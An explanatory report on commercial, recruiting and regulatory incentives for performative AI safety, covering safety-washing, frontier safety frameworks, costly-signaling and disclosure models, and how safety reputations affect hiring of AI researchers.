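# Commercial, Recruiting and Regulatory Incentives for Performative AI Safety

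## What performative AI safety is and whom it addresses

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Performative AI safety consists of statements and activities presented as AI safety that mainly affect an audience's opinion rather than the risk. For example, a company might announce a safety team but give it no power over products, or a researcher might present an ordinary gain in a model's ability as progress on safety.

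A reputation for care is valuable to an AI company, which has to win over scarce researchers, cautious business customers, governments, investors, and lawmakers who are still working out how to regulate it. Researchers outside the companies have a similar but smaller incentive to appear careful, since they need grants and publications. Most of the people who give these rewards cannot watch the safety work itself, so they judge by what the company or researcher shows them. This means that a company or researcher can get some of these rewards by appearing to do safety work without doing it.

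People disagree about how much of the industry's safety talk fits this description, and some of the accusers have a stake in the answer. Uljan Sharka, the founder of a rival company, makes the charge most bluntly in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) examines a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Legum, a journalist, judged the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models.

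### Where the word "safety-washing" comes from

Misleading safety talk is usually called safety-washing, after greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the term for AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post is about alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get systems to pursue the goals people intend. The field was attracting money, attention and people, and Scholl expected that as it grew, more people would have reason to portray themselves or their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were.

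Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted knowing nothing about it beyond what was on the company's website. The word may be older, since one reader commented under *Safetywashing* that people working on AI ethics were already using it in 2018.

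Other forum writers soon applied the term to whole companies. They used safety-washing to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. A company could do this, they wrote, by picking whichever theory of safety is most convenient, or by using "safety" to mean something easier, such as a chatbot that avoids offensive remarks. It could also start a safety team and feature it in the press, but give it little power.

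*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper that shares its title with Scholl's post, gave the word a technical sense by using it for capability improvements misrepresented as safety advances. To find out how much scope there was for this, the researchers scored 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. From the results they calculated a single "capabilities score" for each model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) followed the capabilities score.

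Some safety benchmarks correlated strongly with the capabilities score. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with that score, while the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. By this measure, MT-Bench is about as much a test of capability as the capability tests are, and a developer can raise its score by training a bigger model and doing no safety work. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and a high correlation shows only that developers could present capability gains as safety progress, not that any did. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

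Scholl was describing people who portray their work misleadingly, but in the 2024 sense even an honest researcher can publish a benchmark that lends itself to safety-washing.

People who use the term "safety-washing" also disagree about whether it implies an intent to deceive. Some safety researchers hear it as a charge of bad motives, and object when critics apply it to colleagues who clearly care about risk and may just be wrong. Others reply that hardly anyone sets out to deceive, but a researcher at a company with billions of dollars at stake can drift into the convenient view without noticing. On this view, the term fits whenever incentives explain the work better than concern about risk does. Another worry is that the term can easily become a way to attack people who favour a different approach to AI safety, when nobody knows which approach is right. An outsider can measure a factory's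 emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure how safe an AI company is.

A related term, "safety theatre", is used to criticise the idea of safety itself. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) discuss the harm people can suffer in relationships with human-like chatbots. They object that the language of "AI safety" frames this harm as a malfunction or a user's mistake, which the company can address with a technical fix or a disclosure. They compare this with a language of accountability, which frames the harm as structural and a matter for outside regulators.

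### False claims, weak work and sincere work

Critics tend to use one label for three situations that call for different evidence.

A company can make a false claim about safety. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. No court has yet tested the allegation, but a court could do so by comparing what the company told people with what was true.

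A company can also make a true claim about work that does little. For example, a developer might accurately announce that its new model scores higher than the old one on the alignment benchmark MT-Bench. That score doesn't show whether the model is any less likely to do harm than a model of that size would have been anyway.

A company can also do sincere and useful work that improves its reputation. In the same month, Neely writes, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own risk teams. METR will publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, though Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. The arrangement makes Anthropic look good, but it also lets outsiders see things they could not see before, which a purely decorative measure would not do. How much it affects risk depends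 on what METR finds and publishes, and on how Anthropic responds.

Sincerity is of limited use in sorting such cases, because it is hard to establish from outside and does not determine whether an action reduces risk. A founder who believes everything they say about safety can run a company whose safety team changes nothing, and one who only wants to please customers can pay for monitoring that catches a dangerous failure.

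Payoffs are easier to study than motives. The relevant questions are what a company gains if an audience believes its safety claims, and whether it would gain as much without doing the safety work. If it would, everyone has less incentive to do the work, including sincere people, because they also have budgets and competitors.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

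A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under a typical framework, the company names capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model approaches a threshold, the company has to add protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up). If those protections are not good enough, the company has to stop developing or deploying the model.

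The frameworks differ most on the demanding provisions. All twelve contain measures against misuse of a released model and provide for updating the policy, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

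Frameworks began as voluntary documents. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. Developers still write the text and choose the thresholds, and they may revise them. SB 53 requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers often revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023.

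### What real safety work costs

People would have little reason to fake careful work if it required no sacrifice. The sacrifices fall into a few categories, and nearly every category has an example from 2026.

Safety work needs staff who could otherwise be improving the next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such work throughout a model's life: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use the model, and protection against misuse once the public has it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (this is training by reward, and such runs are among the largest a developer does). Writing this documentation takes staff time and may delay the run. Ideally, the documentation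 would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Monitoring also uses computing power, which developers never have enough of. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Delay loses a company money and sometimes goodwill. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 over Astra's hacking ability, and that some business customers lost access in the middle of a task without warning. Refusing business can lose a company more. Voss also reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use its technology for autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, according to Voss.

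A company that publishes a detailed account of how it tests and protects its models helps its competitors as well as regulators. California's legislators recognised this in SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Companies therefore have a fair reason to withhold some details, but doing so leaves readers with less to check.

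The expense of safety work does not measure its value. Companies label as "safety" some work they would have to do anyway to make a product people would buy. This work can still reduce risk, but an observer can learn little from it about how much the company would give up for safety.

### Who is watching, and what they can see

The people whose good opinion matters to a developer see very different parts of its work.

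Recruits can read a company's research and its framework, and they can talk to current and former employees. Some employees speak publicly when they leave, as Legum describes Jacob Coxon doing when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. But recruits cannot see how the company behaves when a safety finding threatens a launch date until after they have taken the job.

Customers know the product well because they use it daily, and large customers can ask for certificates and contract terms, but they learn almost nothing about training or internal testing. Investors see financial accounts and legal disclosures, from which they can judge revenue much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe.

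Lawmakers and their officials have gained the most from the new laws. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as companies designing and disclosing their own practices while government bodies verify the claims. Verification is the less developed part, and the report recommends that California strengthen it. Moses (2026) says more bluntly in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no rule sets a standard a model must meet before release. Independent experts are also scarce. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

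Foundations and government agencies that fund research see proposals, papers and past results. A grant-maker without technical staff may have to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

Peers, including other researchers, rival developers and specialist evaluators, are the best-equipped audience. They can run their own tests on a released model and notice when a company quietly weakens a promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in July 2026 that the largest had weakened key commitments. Its highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic. A few peers now see much more than the public does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine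 the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workplace on the company's premises.

| Audience | What a developer or researcher gains | What the audience can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | Skilled staff who might have gone elsewhere | Published research and policies, accounts from current and former staff; daily practice only after joining |
| Customers, including governments | Sales and renewals | The product's behaviour, contract terms, certificates and audits |
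| Investors | Capital on better terms | Accounts, legal disclosures, incidents that become public |
| Lawmakers | Lighter or more convenient rules | Published frameworks, incident reports, confidential risk summaries where a law requires them |
| Funders | Grants | Proposals, papers, past results |
| Peers | Standing, citations, collaborators | Methods and data that authors share, their own tests of released models; internal practice if the developer lets them in |

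## When a safety claim carries information

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how people judge what they cannot inspect, starting with how employers judge job applicants, who know more about themselves than the employers do. The resulting models help show when an action is good evidence about whoever takes it.

### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who learns how productive people are only some time after hiring them. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. All of them can get an education, which in this example doesn't make them more productive. Each unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant one half, counting money, time and effort.

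Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least e units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will get either exactly e units or none, because any other amount adds to their costs without raising their pay. A less productive applicant has 2 − e left after paying for the education and 1 without it, so the education isn't worth getting if e is above 1. A more productive applicant has 2 − e/2 left, so it is worth getting if e is below 2. If e is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education. The employer finds that the educated applicants are worth 2 and has no reason to change the pay scale.

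Education is good evidence in this market only because it is easier for the better applicants to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would face the same choice and make the same decision.

### A costly practice and a cheap policy

The reasoning carries over to AI developers. Call a developer careful if it does the safety work its audience hopes for, and careless if it doesn't. Let B be what a developer gains when its audience believes it is careful, and suppose that some visible safety practice costs a careful developer c1 and a careless one c2. The careful developer adopts the practice if B is at least c1. The careless one leaves it alone if B is at most c2. So the practice separates them when

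c1 ≤ B ≤ c2

Suppose B is $100 million, c1 is $60 million and c2 is $140 million. Adopting the practice would gain a careful developer $40 million and lose a careless one $40 million. Only careful developers adopt it, so an audience that sees the practice can safely conclude that the developer is careful.

A published safety policy in place of the practice would cost either developer 2 to write. If the audience took the policy as proof of care, each developer would gain 98 by publishing one. Both would therefore publish, and the audience couldn't use the policy to tell them apart.

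Developers may keep publishing such a policy even after audiences realize it conveys nothing. Suppose half of all developers are careful and an audience values each developer by the odds that it is careful. A developer with a policy is then worth 50 more to the audience than one it knows to be careless. If the audience treats any developer without a policy as careless, publishing still brings a net gain of 48. Spence found that an entry requirement in the job market can likewise last indefinitely even when everybody meets it and it conveys nothing.

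The existence of a frontier safety framework probably carries little information, particularly where the law now requires one. The contents are better evidence because the demanding provisions differ between developers. AI could also make polished safety documents easier for everyone to produce. An audience would then need another signal that AI cannot produce so easily. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models this case.

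A practice can also stop separating careful developers from careless ones when the reward changes. If B rises from 100 to 160, the careless developer now gains 20 by adopting the practice, so both developers adopt it. If B falls to 50, neither does. A signal that worked when a reputation for safety was worth little can therefore fail once large contracts depend on it, even though the practice has not changed. Spence also noted that if education raises productivity enough to pay for itself, everyone gets it and it may no longer distinguish anyone. Safety work that also helps sell a product has the same problem.

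### Why the costs would differ

This argument depends on the signal costing a careless developer more than a careful one (c2 > c1), which is far from guaranteed. Both pay the same for computing power and salaries. A careless developer that hires fifty safety researchers and ignores their advice may even spend less on the signal, since it pays the same wages and never delays a product.

A safety practice burdens careless developers more than careful ones when it causes trouble specifically for a company with something to hide. Admitting an outside evaluator takes staff time and gives up some secrecy at any company, but a careless company also risks a damaging report. A binding promise to halt development under certain conditions is a greater burden on a company that would otherwise have carried on. A careful developer may also put some value on avoiding accidents, which offsets part of the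 burden.

Differences in wealth can make the comparison unreliable. A rich, careless company may find it easier to pay 140 than a small, careful company finds it to pay 60. In that case, an audience that judges companies by total spending will mostly learn which one is rich.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, approaches the same problem by asking how hard a signal is to fake. In one of Rosenstock's examples, a Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which is difficult for an animal that isn't fit enough to escape. In another, a poisonous frog warns predators off with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too. Most signals are harder to fake than the frog's and easier than the gazelle's. Attaching a cost to an easily faked signal can keep it honest, provided honest senders can bear the cost. Rosenstock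 sees cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing.

A company's statement of ethical principles may be sincere and still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Rosenstock therefore recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless a safety claim is true.

A true signal can also mislead. A company can advertise a good score on one measure and leave out its bad scores on related ones. Rosenstock says this is so common in business that people rarely call it deception. A measure that starts out informative can also become less so once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Rosenstock's example is the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. Safety benchmarks that favour bigger models, such as MT-Bench, have the same weakness.

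Costly signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, raising e from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts applicants no better and costs the productive ones more. With equal numbers of each kind of applicant, everybody would be better off without the signal, since the employer would pay them all 1.5. A careful developer is in a similar position if it spends 60 on a practice that shows it is careful but does nothing to reduce risk.

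### What checking adds

Checking can separate developers at much lower cost. Suppose a careless developer makes a false safety claim, which costs it k. With probability q somebody catches it, and the developer then gains nothing and pays a penalty P. Otherwise it gains B. On average the false claim brings in

(1 − q)B − qP − k

and it stops paying when

q > (B − k)/(B + P)

If B is 100, k is 2, and a developer caught making a false claim loses only the gain it hoped for, it will keep making false claims unless checks catch more than 98% of them. A penalty of 100 lowers that threshold to 49%, and a penalty of 300 lowers it to 24.5%. Making the claim harder to fake also lowers the threshold. With k at 50 and a penalty of 100, it would be 25%.

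Checking effectively raises c2, because the cost of the careless developer's claim now includes the expected loss. The careful developer still pays only 2, far less than the 60 it spent on the costly practice. Certification is meant to work this way, with an auditor checking claims for customers who can't check them themselves.

The formula assumes that checkers never condemn an honest developer, and large penalties make such mistakes more harmful. With a penalty of 300, an honest developer that has a one-in-four chance of a wrongful finding loses 2 on average by making a true claim, so it does better to keep quiet. Wrongful findings are a concern in AI safety, where experts disagree about what a good test is. In practice, the frequency of checks and the penalty for being caught vary a great deal between kinds of claims.

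*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender that can exaggerate by any amount but faces larger penalties for bigger exaggerations, for instance because of random audits. In the equilibria Kartik describes, nearly every sender claims to be better than it is. The audience expects this and discounts every claim, so a sender that told the truth would look worse than it is. The best senders all make the highest claims available, and the audience can't fully tell them apart, however large the penalties are. If the penalties are large enough, though, most claims are close to the truth.

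A developer that describes its testing modestly is at a disadvantage when its competitors all call theirs rigorous. Readers who have learned to discount that word will assume that a company claiming only "some testing" has done very little.

### Claims nobody can check, and evidence anybody can

Cheap talk is at one end of Kartik's scale, where a false claim carries no penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that it can still carry some information. In their model, a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The sender ends up revealing only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the message is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

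An example shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants a regulator to believe the number is 10 points higher than it is. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, the developer would add 10 to all of them, so the regulator can't trust exact numbers. The developer can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 30. If the developer says "below 30", the regulator assumes 15, the middle of the range. If it says "above 30", the regulator assumes 65. A developer whose true number is exactly 30 wants the regulator to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with higher numbers prefer to say "above" and those with lower numbers prefer to say "below", so neither group wants to lie. If the developer wanted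 to add 25 points or more, no message would be credible.

Many safety claims are less informative because the developer wants its audience to think as well of its models as possible. A developer's statements are more useful when it has its own reasons not to exaggerate. For example, it may not want a hospital to rely on a model for a task the model does badly.

Verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, is at the other end of the scale. The basic result, which Grossman and Milgrom worked out in 1981, is surprisingly optimistic because the audience can learn even what a sender withholds, through a process economists call unravelling. Imagine five developers with verified safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If none of them publishes, the audience assumes the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The average among the rest falls to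 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The average then falls to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes, and the audience can work out the last score without seeing it.

Unravelling stops early if silence has an innocent explanation, such as never having run the test. Suppose the audience thinks there is an even chance that a developer has no score, and that developers without one would average 60 if tested. The developers with scores of 20 and 40 then do best to say nothing, because the audience values a silent developer at about 51. A law that made every developer run the test would remove the innocent explanation, even if it did not make anyone publish the result.

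Audiences also have to notice what is missing. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, a sensible buyer wonders about the charts the salesman left in the office. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives reason to doubt that AI users will be so demanding. It argues that AI companies can increase usage through flattery and cues of trustworthiness, and so have less reason to offer output that people can easily verify.

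### Promises about the future

Unlike the claims discussed so far, many safety commitments concern what a developer will do later, when keeping its word may require much larger sacrifices. The closest analysis of this problem, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that did not believe this might attack before the United States had such AI. Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, following Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), and a developer could send a rough equivalent of each.

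| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example between states | Rough equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters and allies can hold it to | A public promise with a penalty for breaking it |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | Money already spent on safety research |
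| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad | A long contract for outside monitoring |
| Reducible cost | At once, with some of it recoverable through later conduct | Assets in escrow, which it recovers by keeping its word | A deposit it recovers by keeping its word |

In Patell and Guest's model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state acquires the AI and chooses whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs can't help the rival tell the two kinds of state apart in this game. Both kinds want to avoid an attack, but the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding one because it also plans to exploit the AI, so it will accept any sunk cost the restrained state would accept.

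The simpler model used the same benefit, B, for careful and careless developers. But a careless developer may gain more from a good reputation, for instance because the strict rules it avoids would have cost it more. If the careless developer gains 150 and the careful one gains 100, a practice that costs them 140 and 60 respectively no longer separates them, because both come out ahead by adopting it.

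Tying hands doesn't separate the two kinds of state in the basic version of the game either, but it can still work. If a state would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain by exploiting the AI, even an aggressive state keeps its promise, and the rival can hold off without knowing which kind of state it faces.

If the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, customers and regulators can rely on the promise without knowing whether the company is sincere.

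Finding a large enough penalty is difficult. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial once AI has made a state far richer and too strong for other states to punish. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders change, or change their minds, after making the promise. They think private diplomatic assurances are not credible, because an insincere state could give them just as easily. They also consider measures that would make the feared action impossible, but rivals would struggle to verify these.

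Developers resemble states only up to a point, because a company answers to courts, staff and customers, who can usually still punish it after a profitable launch. The comparison is closer if a company expects its next model to be worth more than any fine. Type shift applies directly to companies, since boards replace executives and companies rewrite their frameworks. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which applies costly signals to AI, notes that companies and governments may also want different things. A promise from one therefore does not necessarily commit the other.

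### Why a developer might withhold a true warning

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows why a developer with real evidence of danger might not publish it, and why silence isn't always a bad sign. The motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement alerted the people who could fix the flaws, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

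In Ding's model, a laboratory may find verifiable evidence of a hazard, and it alone knows how advanced its research is. It can publish a warning, at some cost, or stay silent. Advanced laboratories find hazards more often, so its only rival treats a warning as a hint of progress and decides whether to speed up its own research. If the rival speeds up, the laboratory is hurt more when it has a valuable lead. An accident also becomes more likely, and it would harm both companies. But the warning also prompts others to take precautions, which makes an accident less likely.

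Whenever a warning might prompt the rival to speed up, advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often than others do. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a hazard publish a warning, against 28% of the rest. Of two laboratories with the same evidence and the same cost of reporting, sometimes only the less advanced one will publish. The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it always did, so many advanced laboratories would withhold warnings that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

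Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings produces more warnings but can raise the risk of an accident. If a laboratory's only return from a warning is a lower risk of the shared accident, the warnings it chooses to publish must reduce that risk overall, or it would have no reason to publish them. A subsidy or good publicity removes this guarantee. When Ding raises the total return on reporting from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one. Warnings go from lowering the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points to raising it by 0.077.

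A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem works better. When the return for public warnings is 4, adding this channel alongside them cuts the share of public warnings that the rival responds to from 61% to about 8%, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

These figures come from numbers Ding chose to illustrate the model, so they don't estimate how real companies behave. Ding also says that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The model does suggest that it's useful to ask what a developer gained by publishing a warning, apart from a safer world. It also gives an honest reason for silence, though outsiders can't easily tell that reason from a dishonest one.

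### What the models leave out

Spence assumed many applicants who each enter the market too rarely to have a reputation to protect. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they make safety claims year after year. A company that expects to need its audience's trust again has more to lose from a false claim, which has the same effect as a larger P. This deterrent is weaker if the company thinks one upcoming product will decide the competition.

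The models also represent a developer as a single person with one level of care. In a real company, the researcher who writes a commitment, the executive who signs it and the manager facing a launch date may want different things. The company may also guard carefully against biological weapons but pay little attention to harm from chatbots. Good evidence of care in one area can then give an audience false confidence about another.

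A practice that costs 60 may be worth adopting to win a government contract but not to attract recruits, and one announcement usually reaches both audiences. In most of these models, the audience draws the right conclusion from what it sees and discounts exaggeration by the right amount. An audience that takes claims at face value rewards careless developers more than the models predict.

Perhaps the most serious problem with applying these models to AI is that they assume the sender knows the truth about itself. Spence's applicants know what education costs them, and Ding's laboratory knows whether it has found a hazard. An AI developer may not know how dangerous its own system is, because its tests can miss hazards. It can pay for an expensive practice, invite outside checks and report everything it finds, and still be wrong about how dangerous the system is.

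## Safety reputation in the competition for researchers

Few people know how to build and study the largest AI models, and developers pay heavily for them. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. A reputation for safety may therefore be worth a lot of money to a developer if it helps attract or keep researchers.

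### What a reputation is worth in pay

Suppose a researcher has two offers for similar work and would give up $100,000 a year to be at the more careful company. If the other company offers $1 million, the careful one can hire the researcher for a little over $900,000, or win easily by matching the offer. If 500 recruits have the same preference, a reputation for being careful is worth about $50 million a year to the company.

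A reputation for safety may not lower a company's payroll. The company can rarely set pay by how much each person cares about safety, so if some of the people it needs don't care at all, it may have to offer everyone the market rate. It still benefits, because fewer candidates turn it down and it can choose from better ones.

The best-known evidence that scientists make this kind of trade is the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which compared the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received. Employers that let their scientists publish tended to offer less money. The pattern appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person, perhaps because abler scientists get both better pay and more freedom.

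Stern's result carries over to AI safety only by analogy. Publishing also helps a scientist get the next job, so some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay to advance their careers. They could also check the journals to see whether an employer's scientists published. Somebody joining an AI company can't check its daily practice in advance and accepts lower pay based on a belief about the company, so a careless company can save the same $100,000 if it inspires the same belief.

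A careless company may not keep benefiting from a reputation for safety, though, because recruits can see how it operates once they join. If a recruit quits on discovering the truth, and finding and training a replacement costs $300,000, the company comes out ahead only if the discovery takes more than three years or something else keeps the recruit there. Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave too early, might do so.

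### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks that competition for recruits can improve the whole industry, a process he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, X. When one of them accepts, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

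Anthropic's CEO was already telling this story at a 2024 conference. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying that after five such explanations the rival "gets really sick of it", and that before long "they have a team that's doing the same thing."

This mechanism is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on goodwill. A rival that dislikes Anthropic and thinks X is a waste of time still has a reason to adopt X if it keeps losing people because it lacks X.

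The evidence that it works this way is mostly Amodei's word. The story makes his own company look good, he doesn't say what X was in any particular case, and he doesn't witness rivals' decisions. Recruits who chose Anthropic for its shares may also prefer to give a nobler reason, especially when their new boss has just suggested one, so rivals could be hearing about X more often than it decides a recruit's choice.

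Two practices have visibly spread since Anthropic adopted them. One is the frontier safety framework, but the idea came from METR, so companies could learn of it without a candidate turning down their job offer, and large developers now also have state laws to comply with. The other is giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced this a month after Anthropic did, which suggests quick copying, but OpenAI had already brought in METR over the summer to investigate a serious security incident, and Amodei himself mentions a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry. Recruiting may have contributed in both cases, but both can be explained without it.

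Fewer companies adopted conditions for halting development in their frameworks than adopted measures against misuse, which gives some idea of what gets copied. A company that wants to stop losing candidates to a rival has to match the parts of the rival's safety work that candidates can see, and these are often easier to match.

| Practice a candidate might cite | What the candidate can see before joining | What only staff usually learn |
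|---|---|---|
| A safety team | Its leaders, size and publications | Whether it gets computing power and can delay a launch |
| A safety framework | The thresholds and promised responses | How managers interpret them under pressure |
| Outside evaluators | Who they are and what they publish | Which requests for access the company refused |
| Published safety research | Methods and results | Whether product teams use any of it |

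Amodei's phrase about "a team that's doing the same thing" is a little worrying, because a company can easily announce a team. OpenAI once had a "superalignment" team to work out how to control future, much more powerful systems. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, writes that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised and disbanded it after less than a year. While the team existed, a candidate comparing employers would have seen a company with a prominent group working on the right problem. Published research is a more promising signal, because a rival can't match it without doing at least some of the work.

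Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about the end of August 2026, raises a different objection. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he thinks Anthropic's example may have little effect on rivals who don't trust it. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese account, adds that Zarkesh faulted Amodei for giving a single sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI.

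This objection seems right about persuasion but weaker about recruiting, since rivals can resent a company and still imitate it. It is strongest for practices that a company can't sensibly adopt alone. If a developer slows down and its rivals don't, it may lose customers and eventually recruits, since many researchers want to work on the best models. Amodei acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

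The Future of Life Institute found that the largest developers had weakened their commitments, and recruiting pressure did not prevent that either. The developers might have weakened them further if they had no recruits to worry about, but this cannot be observed.

### What the movement of engineers shows

People usually cite figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there at the end of their second year, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

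SignalFire took its retention numbers from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and sometimes forget to update. It left out companies such as xAI that were too new to have two years of data, and it couldn't separate Meta's AI researchers from the rest of Meta. It also doesn't explain whether it adjusted the 8-to-1 and 11-to-1 ratios for company size, which could make a large difference. If one company has three times as many engineers as another, and 5% of each company's engineers move to the other every year, three people will go to the smaller company for each one who goes to the larger, even though neither is more attractive.

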